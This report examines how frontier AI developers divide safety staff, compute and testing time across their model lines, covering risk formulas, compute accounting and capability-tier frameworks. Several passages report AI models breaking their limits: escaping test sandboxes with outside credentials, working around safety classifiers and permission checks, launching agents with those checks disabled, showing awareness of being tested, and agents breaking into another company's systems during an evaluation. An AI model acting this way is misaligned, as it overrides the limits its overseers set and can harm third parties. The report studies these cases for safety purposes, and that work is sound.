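# Allocating safety resources across several frontier AI models: ranking methods and organisational obstacles

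## The allocation problem

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies train them, and by late 2026 each of the largest offered several at once, from expensive models for hard technical work to cheap ones for everyday questions. Any of these models can do harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its developer did not intend, so each needs testing and safeguards. The staff and computers for that work are scarce, and those assigned to one model are unavailable for another. The allocation problem is how to divide these safety resources among a company's models to reduce their total risk as much as possible. Agencies that protect cities from terrorist attacks, or computer networks from intruders, face the same kind of problem, and many of the methods an AI company could use come from them.

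### Model lines

The natural unit for such a division is the model line, which is a model or family of models that one company develops, releases and maintains as a separate product, including models that only its own staff use. A single version is too short-lived to serve as the unit. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon had replaced it by late November, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026).

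Releases also come in clusters. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven launches from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. All seven models have closed weights, meaning that the company keeps control of the numbers that a model acquires in training and that fix its behaviour. Anthropic's two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, sit above its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines, and it had renewed Haiku in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. OpenAI's two were GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional and research work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for daily tasks. In October OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates computers. Google's three were Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google also has a family of open models, Gemma, which appears beside Gemini on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page.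 On 15 October, Meta had made the weights of one of its strongest models available for anyone to download, the same day it published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Greater capability and a larger audience both raise a line's risk, but the most capable line usually has fewer users than the cheap one. Google gives free users only Hydrogen, which also runs in its web search, while among consumers only Ultra subscribers can choose Carbon, its strongest model. At Anthropic, the default for the Free and Pro plans in mid-2026 was Claude Sonnet 5, which *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as far less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models of the time. A company that ranked its lines by capability would put the flagship first, but ranking them by number of users might well put it last.

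The gap in capability between neighbouring model lines can be small, too. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which only approved customers can use, found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. On this measure, the safeguards on Opus limit access to nearly as much capability as the restrictions on Mythos do.

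Capability does not determine how a model behaves when nobody is misusing it, either. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that should keep a model away from other systems. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, which is from a cheaper line, and 21% for Mythos 5.1, which is about ten weeks older than Mythos 5.2. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 calls for some caution because the 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

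Access to tools also matters. A model that only writes text needs a person to carry out any harm the text describes, whereas Terra can click and type on its own. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's free model as one for "agentic workflows", in which a model takes a series of actions with software for a user. The ability to act is therefore not limited to expensive models.

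Releasing a model's weights openly removes many safeguards. Meta cannot monitor what people ask Muse Spark Open when they run it on their own machines, and it cannot recall their copies. Meta therefore gave the model additional safety post-training (the late stage of training that shapes how a model responds). The model can run on two desktop computers, and Meta invites developers to train it further, which could weaken the refusals that the additional post-training taught it.

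Developers also have models that the public never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which it has no plans to release. Internal use is not necessarily safer than public use. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic first deployed models with them.

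### One set of weights, two lines

Two model lines can share the same weights. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the release, describes as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its classifiers block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

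Whether Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 should count as one entry or two depends on the kind of safety work. Anthropic ran its tests for catastrophic capabilities on Mythos 5.1, and the findings about the weights also apply to Fable 5.1. The safeguards differ, because a member of the public who wants to misuse the model has to get past classifiers that a vetted biologist may not face. A flaw in the trained model, such as a tendency to work around permission checks, is present in both products. A company that counted sets of weights would therefore overlook the difference in safeguards, while one that counted products could list the same flaw twice.

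One model line can also depend on another. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). The most dangerous questions put to the newest line therefore go to an older one, which Anthropic has to keep safe for as long as the arrangement lasts. OpenAI seems to be moving towards something similar. A Romanian news report, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), describes extra filters on some cybersecurity requests to the new models and plans to expand Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted security specialists tools with fewer restrictions.

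### What the lines compete for

The four kinds of safety resources are staff, computing power, testing time and release delay. Some staff are very hard to replace because few people have their expertise. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic brought in specialists in virology and in biological and chemical defence, who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Some of the biologists had already done the same with Mythos 5. While these specialists work on one model, they are unavailable for the others. Computing power is scarce because safety work uses processors that could otherwise train models or serve customers. Automated tests use them before release, and monitoring uses them for as long as the model line has users.

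Testing time is the period between when a model is nearly finished and when it launches. Google's three November launches fell within nine days, so any specialist who had to examine all three models had to do so at nearly the same time. Anthropic has a rule that saves testing time by allowing it to skip the most laborious investigations for models that do not push the frontier. These include uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic reasons that the results would probably not change its assessment of the risk.

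Delaying a release reduces revenue and weakens a developer's market position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models. Anthropic used the pause to build a classifier that monitors this training. Most of the work then resumed, but some training environments stayed shut until staff could review them by hand, so a shortage of one safety resource, staff time, prolonged the use of another, delay.

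Within limits, a company can choose which resources to use to release a model safely. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, "both safely and quickly", so it set the safeguards conservatively enough that they would sometimes stop harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The quick release inconvenienced some users and left Anthropic to develop more precise classifiers later. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

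### Risk and marginal return

To compare such uses of resources, a company needs to measure how much each one reduces risk. The usual approach splits risk into parts and multiplies them. The examples in the table below all come from one invented case, in which people try to get a model to produce malicious software.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How often, in a given period, somebody attempts a harmful use or a model itself begins a harmful action | People ask the model for malicious software 200 times a month. |
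| Vulnerability | The probability that such an attempt succeeds, given the model's capabilities and the safeguards in place | One request in 100 gets past the safeguards and yields software that works. |
| Impact | The expected harm if the attempt succeeds ("consequence" in the counterterrorism literature) | Each success causes $50,000 of damage on average. |
| Expected loss | The average harm over the period: threat × vulnerability × impact | The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $100,000 a month. |
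| Marginal return | The risk that the next unit of safety resources removes | One more engineer on the classifier would cut the vulnerability to 0.008, and so the expected loss by $20,000 a month. |

Threat covers the model's own conduct as well as that of its users. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched further agents with those checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If a model is heavily used, even that rate can produce a steady number of such cases.

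A model's capability affects its risk mainly by changing how vulnerable it is to misuse. A model that cannot write working malicious software is hardly vulnerable to being used for that purpose, whatever its safeguards, but weak safeguards would matter a great deal on a more capable model.

Ranking lines by expected loss can give a different order from ranking them by marginal return, and allocation should follow marginal return. Suppose that another engineer would achieve almost nothing on the line that loses $100,000 a month, because the easy improvements are already in place. That engineer would do more good on a line that loses $30,000 a month if a simple fix would halve the loss. Anthropic's rule on uplift trials follows the same logic. The company says that another costly test of the weaker models would be unlikely to change its view, but it does not say that those models are harmless.

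### Work for one line and work for several

The marginal return on safety work is easiest to assign when the work lowers risk in a single model line, as the extra safety training of Muse Spark Open does. Shared safety work, such as general monitoring tools and much research on alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its developer intends), lowers risk in several lines at once. After its pause, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that methods similar to those behind Astra brought Astra's advances in alignment, among other things, to two cheaper models.

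Some safety work carries over only in part. Anthropic's classifier for training environments was a modified version of one for cybersecurity evaluations, so the second use took less work than the first but still took some. According to GoogleWatchBlog, Neon is technically a derivative of Carbon that Google tuned for speed. Safety work on Carbon probably carries over to Neon, but the tuning may have undone some of it, so somebody would have to check.

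Shared work is hard to fund if each team looks after its own line. Let one more unit of it cost *c*, and let it remove risk worth *b*₁ in the first line, *b*₂ in the second, and so on up to *b*ₙ. The company as a whole gains whenever

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *c*,

but the team behind the first line gains only if *b*₁ > *c*. Take a monitoring tool that costs $10,000 a month and lowers the expected loss by $6,000 a month in each of three lines. The company gets $18,000 of safety for $10,000. The team that pays for the tool gets $6,000 for the same money, and the other two teams get $6,000 each for nothing. Each team therefore does best to wait for another to build it, and possibly nobody does. Economists call this a public goods problem, and it can arise even if every team cares about safety, so long as each answers only for its own line.

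The problem does not always arise. If the tool were worth $11,000 a month to the flagship line alone, the flagship's team would pay for it and the other lines would benefit too. Companies whose cheaper models inherit methods from an expensive one may get much of their shared work this way. Work that helps every line only a little is most at risk of neglect.

### How far the public record reaches

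Outsiders cannot do these calculations for a company's real model lines. Developers publish some spending figures and their capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic issues a system card with each release and, less often, a risk report covering all its models together. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". This overall rating does not show which line contributes most to the risk.

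Most of the numbers needed for a comparison are missing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users but does not divide them among Astra, Sol and the other lines. Anthropic's figure of 55% fewer blocks gives only a relative change, and even the total number of blocks would not be a count of attempts at harm, because the classifiers also stop harmless requests. Threat should be the easiest of the three factors to count, so the other two should be even harder to estimate from outside.

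No developer appears to have published a ranking of its own model lines by threat, vulnerability and impact. Companies may well draw up such rankings privately, and they would have good reason not to publish them, since a list of the most vulnerable lines would help attackers. The decisions visible from outside, such as extra training for an open model or fewer trials for a weak one, are consistent with either a careful ranking or case-by-case judgement.

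## Counting what is spent on safety now

A company needs to know where its safety resources are now before it can move them to where they would remove more risk. Ordinary accounts do not show this. Epoch AI divides the spending of three developers (Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai) into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. Safety work falls under all four categories and is not listed separately, so a company that wants to know what it spends on safety has to count it separately.

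### Building the account

A company can count the four safety resources in different units: staff in working hours, computing power in GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour), testing time in days and release delay in lost revenue. Converting everything into money at the start would hide shortages, since a company with plenty of cash may still be unable to hire another virologist in time for a launch.

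Some of these quantities are easier to collect than others. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track how far AI systems have taken over AI research, and several of their measures would also help count what a company spends on safety. They consider it relatively straightforward for a company to report how many researchers it has and how it distributes its computing power. They suggest time-tracking software to measure how researchers divide their time, which is harder to establish.

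*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database that would cover every GPU-hour a company uses. In its example, each entry gives the type of work, the user, the type of processor, the hours, the model and the data. The company then weights the hours, because newer processors do more work per hour, and sorts the entries into categories. Dean and Larsen want the database to help slow AI development, but a company could also use the records to count the computing power it uses for safety.

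Sorting the entries requires deciding what counts as safety. Uplift trials and alignment research clearly do. The classifiers that screen customers' requests are less obvious, because they run as part of the service and a company might book them as a cost of serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the same proposal, gives an invented company's disclosure in which safeguard classifiers take 4% of all computing power and research on things other than capability takes another 4%. If that company counted only the research as safety work, it would leave out about half of the computing power it uses for safety.

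Work that makes a model both safer and more capable is harder to classify. Training a model to reliably follow instructions prevents some harmful accidents, and customers will also pay for that reliability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing power, of which 6 serve only safety, 10 serve safety and capability equally, and 84 serve only capability. For the same work, its safety share is 6% if it counts the mixed work as capability, 11% if it splits the mixed work in half, and 16% if it counts all the mixed work as safety.

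The best rule depends on what the account is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support legal or voluntary limits on capability research. A company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel its work, so they would rather class harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the limit. They also leave out activities that use little computing power. Both choices make sense for a limit on computing power, but they suit an internal safety account less well, because much useful safety work uses little computing power and a manager looking for neglected model lines needs to see the mixed work too. The simplest solution is probably to record mixed work as a third category, so that anyone can calculate the safety share under either rule.

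### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research led by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations as examples of this safety work.

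Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so it called its figures conservative, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In the invented example above, this rule gives 6% rather than 11% or 16%. How far Anthropic's own figure would rise under another rule depends on how much mixed work it does. A person or model must also judge whether each project serves both aims equally or favours one.

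The 12% is the safety share of AI-led research alone, so it cannot be added to the 6%, which is the safety share of all research. If AI-led work had used a quarter of the research computing power that week, its safety projects would have accounted for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would have made up only 4% of the remaining research. AI-led work cannot have used much more than half of the computing power, because its safety projects alone would then have exceeded 6% of the total.

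The higher share does not necessarily mean that automation favours safety, because the 12% measures what went into the research, not what it produced. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is harder to measure than capability, so it may be harder for AI systems to speed up. Agents could use a great deal of computing power on safety projects and still make less progress there than on capability.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less of it than training large frontier models does, Infobae reports. The virologists' test conversations with Mythos 5.1, for example, would add almost nothing to a count of GPU-hours, and delaying a release would add nothing. A company could therefore devote a small share of its computing power to safety but a much larger share of its staff, and Anthropic's figure does not rule this out in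 its own case.

A large training run adds capability research to the denominator, so the safety share falls during the run and rises again afterwards, even if the safety teams' work stays the same. A figure from a single week may therefore depend on when it was measured. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, and it plans to publish them regularly, which would make it easier to tell a change of priorities from a change in the training schedule. Because the measure covers only research, it should exclude the classifiers that run while customers use a model.

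For now the figures depend on Anthropic's own labels. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such measurements. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that all frontier developers regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The audits might not be precise enough to measure a category as small as safety research. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing power, the error could be as large as all the computing power a company like Anthropic uses for safety research.

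Outsiders without access to such records sometimes count publications instead. They sort a company's papers and posts into safety research and everything else, and compare the shares. But developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, and they have less reason to hold back safety research, so safety's share can look larger than it is. Google DeepMind's many publications on scientific applications that have little to do with frontier models make its safety share look smaller. Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate site, which a count of its main research page would miss. Counting publications also gives a paper that took a week the same weight as one that took a year. Publication counts may show whether a company is publishing more about safety than it used to, but they are a poor guide to how it divides its staff or computing power.

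### One pool for everything

Anthropic's registration statement, which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, became public in October 2026. It reports spending of $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million.

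The filing describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does not disclose how Anthropic decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Customers have consistently wanted more computing power than Anthropic had. Because the pool is shared, no model line has its own processors, and the hardware bill covers all lines together. Anthropic would have to use workload records to find out how much each line uses.

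There is no comparable figure for safety. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also told investors in the draft that the returns on this work were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

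Combining the filing with the July measurement gives a rough estimate. If 6% of the $5.93 billion had gone to safety, that would be about $360 million in half a year, or $14 million a week, and about 4% of all spending on computing power. The estimate is only good to an order of magnitude because the $5.93 billion includes some internal use that is not research, the measured week fell just after the half-year ended, and it leaves out salaries.

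### Pledges and proposed shares

In 2023, long before Anthropic measured its share, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It gave the work to a new "superalignment" team, which it dissolved in May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

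Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the 20% would have become a much smaller share of its computing power, because it was 20% of what the company had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had then doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years. For a pledge to keep up with a company's growth, it has to be a share of current computing power, and somebody has to be able to check it.

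In 2024, Bengio and others called for a larger share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets, to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A budget includes salaries, which probably make up more of the cost of safety research than of large training runs, and "ethical use" covers more than the work Anthropic counted. Neither the pledge nor the proposal specifies which models the money should protect.

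### Who gives up the computing power

With a single pool, any extra computing power for safety has to come from another use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out which use should give it up. A company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If *x*, *s* and *i* are their shares, then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

The model starts with 50% of all computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety's share of research computing power alone is 5/55, or about 9%, which is 1.5 times Anthropic's 6%.

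The company begins with an AI that can automate coding and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at the starting shares. The speed of progress at any moment is

*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*,

where *K* is the company's total computing power, *F* is the capability it has reached, and *φ*(*F*) reflects how much better models speed up research. With *ε* set to ½, progress slows by less than the cut in computing power. Take the case in which the company doubles the safety share from 5% to 10%. If capability research pays, its share falls from 50% to 45%, and progress at a given level of capability slows by about 5%. If customers pay, their share falls from 45% to 40%, so they lose a ninth of their computing power, and progress continues at full speed.

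Both options yield the same amount of safety research, but their side effects differ. Slower capability research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each dangerous ability arrives, but it also prolongs the company's exposure to its existing models and delays the finished system and its benefits to customers. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to each new capability.

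The best source of computing power for extra safety work depends mostly on what happens to the computing power that capability research frees when it finishes. In the baseline case, it is better to take it from customers if they will then receive more than 63.5% of all computing power. If they will receive less, some should come from capability research as well. When all the freed computing power can go to customers at once, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they benefit if capability research finishes early and should give up computing power for the extra safety work. When none of it can, because the hardware suits only training, their share stays at 45% and they lose little from a delay.

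Other assumptions also affect the 63.5% threshold. It rises as the regulator allows customers to lose more service, because each further cut hurts them more than the last. Capability research becomes a better source if much of the progress in safety would happen without dedicated computing power, since a delay then gives that progress time to happen.

The answer also changes if capability research's share is above 64%, because a cut then delays progress so little that capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything the cut frees. Gan argues that Anthropic is above 64% because its filing shows that at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That conclusion seems less secure than the 73% suggests, because the figure includes free access to Claude, safety research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates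 that training, research and internal use make up at least 66%, and subtracting 6% of that for safety leaves about 62%. The true share could be above or below 64%, so the advice to Anthropic could depend on how it labels a few percent of its work.

The assumed chance of catastrophe matters a great deal for how much safety research is worth, but much less for who should pay for it. Gan takes a 75% chance at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. Customer-funded safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the 75% chance to 51% and the 25% chance to 14%, while the threshold stays the same in both cases. None of these percentages is an estimate from data, and a reader who thinks safety research reduces the danger more slowly than Gan assumes should expect smaller benefits.

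Gan also finds that promising a constant share in advance has little downside, even before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. This gives some support to fixed pledges and is another reason to account for mixed work separately.

### Dividing the account by model line

Gan's model has one frontier and one group of customers, so a company cannot use it to decide which of its AI models the extra safety research should protect. Anthropic's 6% figure has the same limitation. To use either for allocation, a company has to break down its safety spending by model line.

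Much of the safety spending is easy to divide among model lines if the company already logs its work. Dean and Larsen's example log has entries for a large model, a smaller version, an unreleased preview and a classifier that detects misuse. The first three each belong to a particular line. The classifier might protect all of them, in which case the company needs a rule for allocating its cost.

The monitoring tool from the previous section cost $10,000 a month and removed the same amount of risk in each of three lines, so charging each line about $3,300 would be fair. If one line had most of the users, the company could charge by use instead, which is simple to measure for a classifier that runs on every request. Charging by the risk removed in each line fits the purpose best, but it requires the risk estimates that the account is supposed to inform. Alignment research on future models has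 no users yet, so it may be more honest not to charge it to any line.

The rule for dividing shared safety work between model lines can change how well protected a line appears. The table shows an invented company that has two lines and devotes 6% of its research computing power to safety. It assigns shared safety work to each line in proportion to use, and the cheaper line accounts for three-quarters of use.

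| GPU-hours per week | Flagship line | Cheap line | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Safety work for one line only | 4,600 | 200 | 4,800 |
| Shared safety work, charged by use | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| All safety work | 4,900 | 1,100 | 6,000 |
| Safety share of research | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

The two lines have similar totals in the bottom row, but only 200 hours of safety work are specific to the cheap line. That is 1% of its research, against 5.75% for the flagship. If the cheap line has a weakness that the shared tools do not address, hardly anyone is working on it. If shared work were charged equally to each line, the cheap line's total share would fall from 5.5% to 4%, even though the company's work had not changed. An account by model line should therefore show direct and shared work separately.

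Charges for shared work can also mislead a company about what it would save by retiring a model line. If the company in the table retired its cheap line, the account would imply that this freed 1,100 hours a week of safety work, but only the 200 direct hours would be certain. The flagship would still need the shared tools, so the time spent on them would fall only where it depends on the number of requests.

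The account does not show whether the cheap line needs more than its 200 hours, which could be enough if the model can do little harm, or if a smaller model inherits most of its safety training from the flagship. It does record the hours spent, which the company needs to calculate marginal return. If the company adds 200 hours to the cheap line and successful misuse falls by a tenth, it can compare that result with what another 200 hours achieved on the flagship. A company-wide percentage would show both changes as the same small increase, from 6% to 6.2%.

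## Sorting models into tiers by capability

Whether 200 hours a week of safety work is enough for a cheap model line depends partly on what the model could help someone do. The leading developers address this with a rule that doesn't require estimating expected loss. They test each model for dangerous abilities and assign it to a tier based on the highest capability threshold it has crossed, then apply that tier's safeguards. Each company publishes its version of the rule in its safety framework.

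### The rule at three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI sets the thresholds with very large harms in mind, such as an attack that kills thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table shows the tiers for cybersecurity.

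| Tier | What the model can do | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Neither of the things below | No additional safeguards under the framework |
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
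| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction | Sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |

OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, and agents for internal use if they substantially extend what AI can do. It has to reassess a model if an update makes the model unexpectedly more capable, or if people gain new ways to use it, such as when OpenAI releases the weights. In general, a model needs assessment if it could plausibly cross a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks of crossing it.

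OpenAI starts an assessment with automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. If the results leave doubt, specialists can follow with slower work, such as laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and is responsible for providing the resources. A committee of the board can review the decision, but only the board itself can reverse it.

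The law can cover a different set of models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the company's legal duties, some of which depend on how much computing power a developer used. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. Another applies to AI systems with enough autonomy and access to sensitive assets to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The last applies to AI that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

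Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can proceed. The officer also has to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources".

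Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached a list of required controls to each level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now asks how a developer would need to argue that the risk is under control. This probably fits the safeguards to the model better, but makes it harder to predict how much work a threshold will require.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it regularly tests its most powerful models and sets alert thresholds that warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches a misuse level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

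### First claim on resources

Capability thresholds affect how a company allocates safety resources, even though none of these frameworks sets a budget for each model. A company that follows its own rule cannot release a model above the threshold until the safeguards are ready, so work on that model takes priority over optional improvements to models already on the market. The company can set this priority without estimating how much risk each hour of work removes.

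GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI therefore committed safety resources to Astra before it had finished assessing the model.

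OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) that it covers. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

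The amount of monitoring depended on the tier. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI required monitoring in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Suppose two model lines each use 1,000 GPU-hours a week to run models with tools inside the company, and reinforcement learning and evaluations account for 300 of those hours. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, the line under Astra's rule needs 200 GPU-hours of monitoring a week and the line under Sol's rule needs 60.

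OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Specialists also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

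When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the access limits would prevent customers from doing some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

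Astra's tier explains only part of this spending. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The framework also left open how much protection a Critical model needs. Under its guideline, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level, and it had promised to update the framework before any model got there. In mid-August OpenAI still described a revision as future work, while some Astra training and evaluations continued under the new controls. The tier gave Astra top priority, but OpenAI seems to have worked out how to protect it along the way.

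### Reusing an earlier assessment

Assessments use scarce testing time, so deciding how often to run them is part of allocating resources. Anthropic's original policy required an assessment every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in 2024, explaining in the policy's record of changes that teams were running frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. In its account of the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that the extra time improved the round's quality.

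A company can also save testing time by relying on what it learned from an earlier model. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think the new model is significantly more capable. It may derive the model by distillation (training it on another model's outputs), fine-tuning (training the same model further) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run). Models derived from GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra do not qualify for this exemption, because both crossed the High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI can still save work on them by reusing safeguards, and it expects most releases to need few new ones.

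Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It can also wait until the next risk report to cover a new model that is not significantly more capable than its predecessors.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act, sets more detailed conditions. Its safety chapter lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has been through the full process with acceptable results. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios or score higher on relevant lightweight tests. It must also have no known differences, for instance in its tools or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk.

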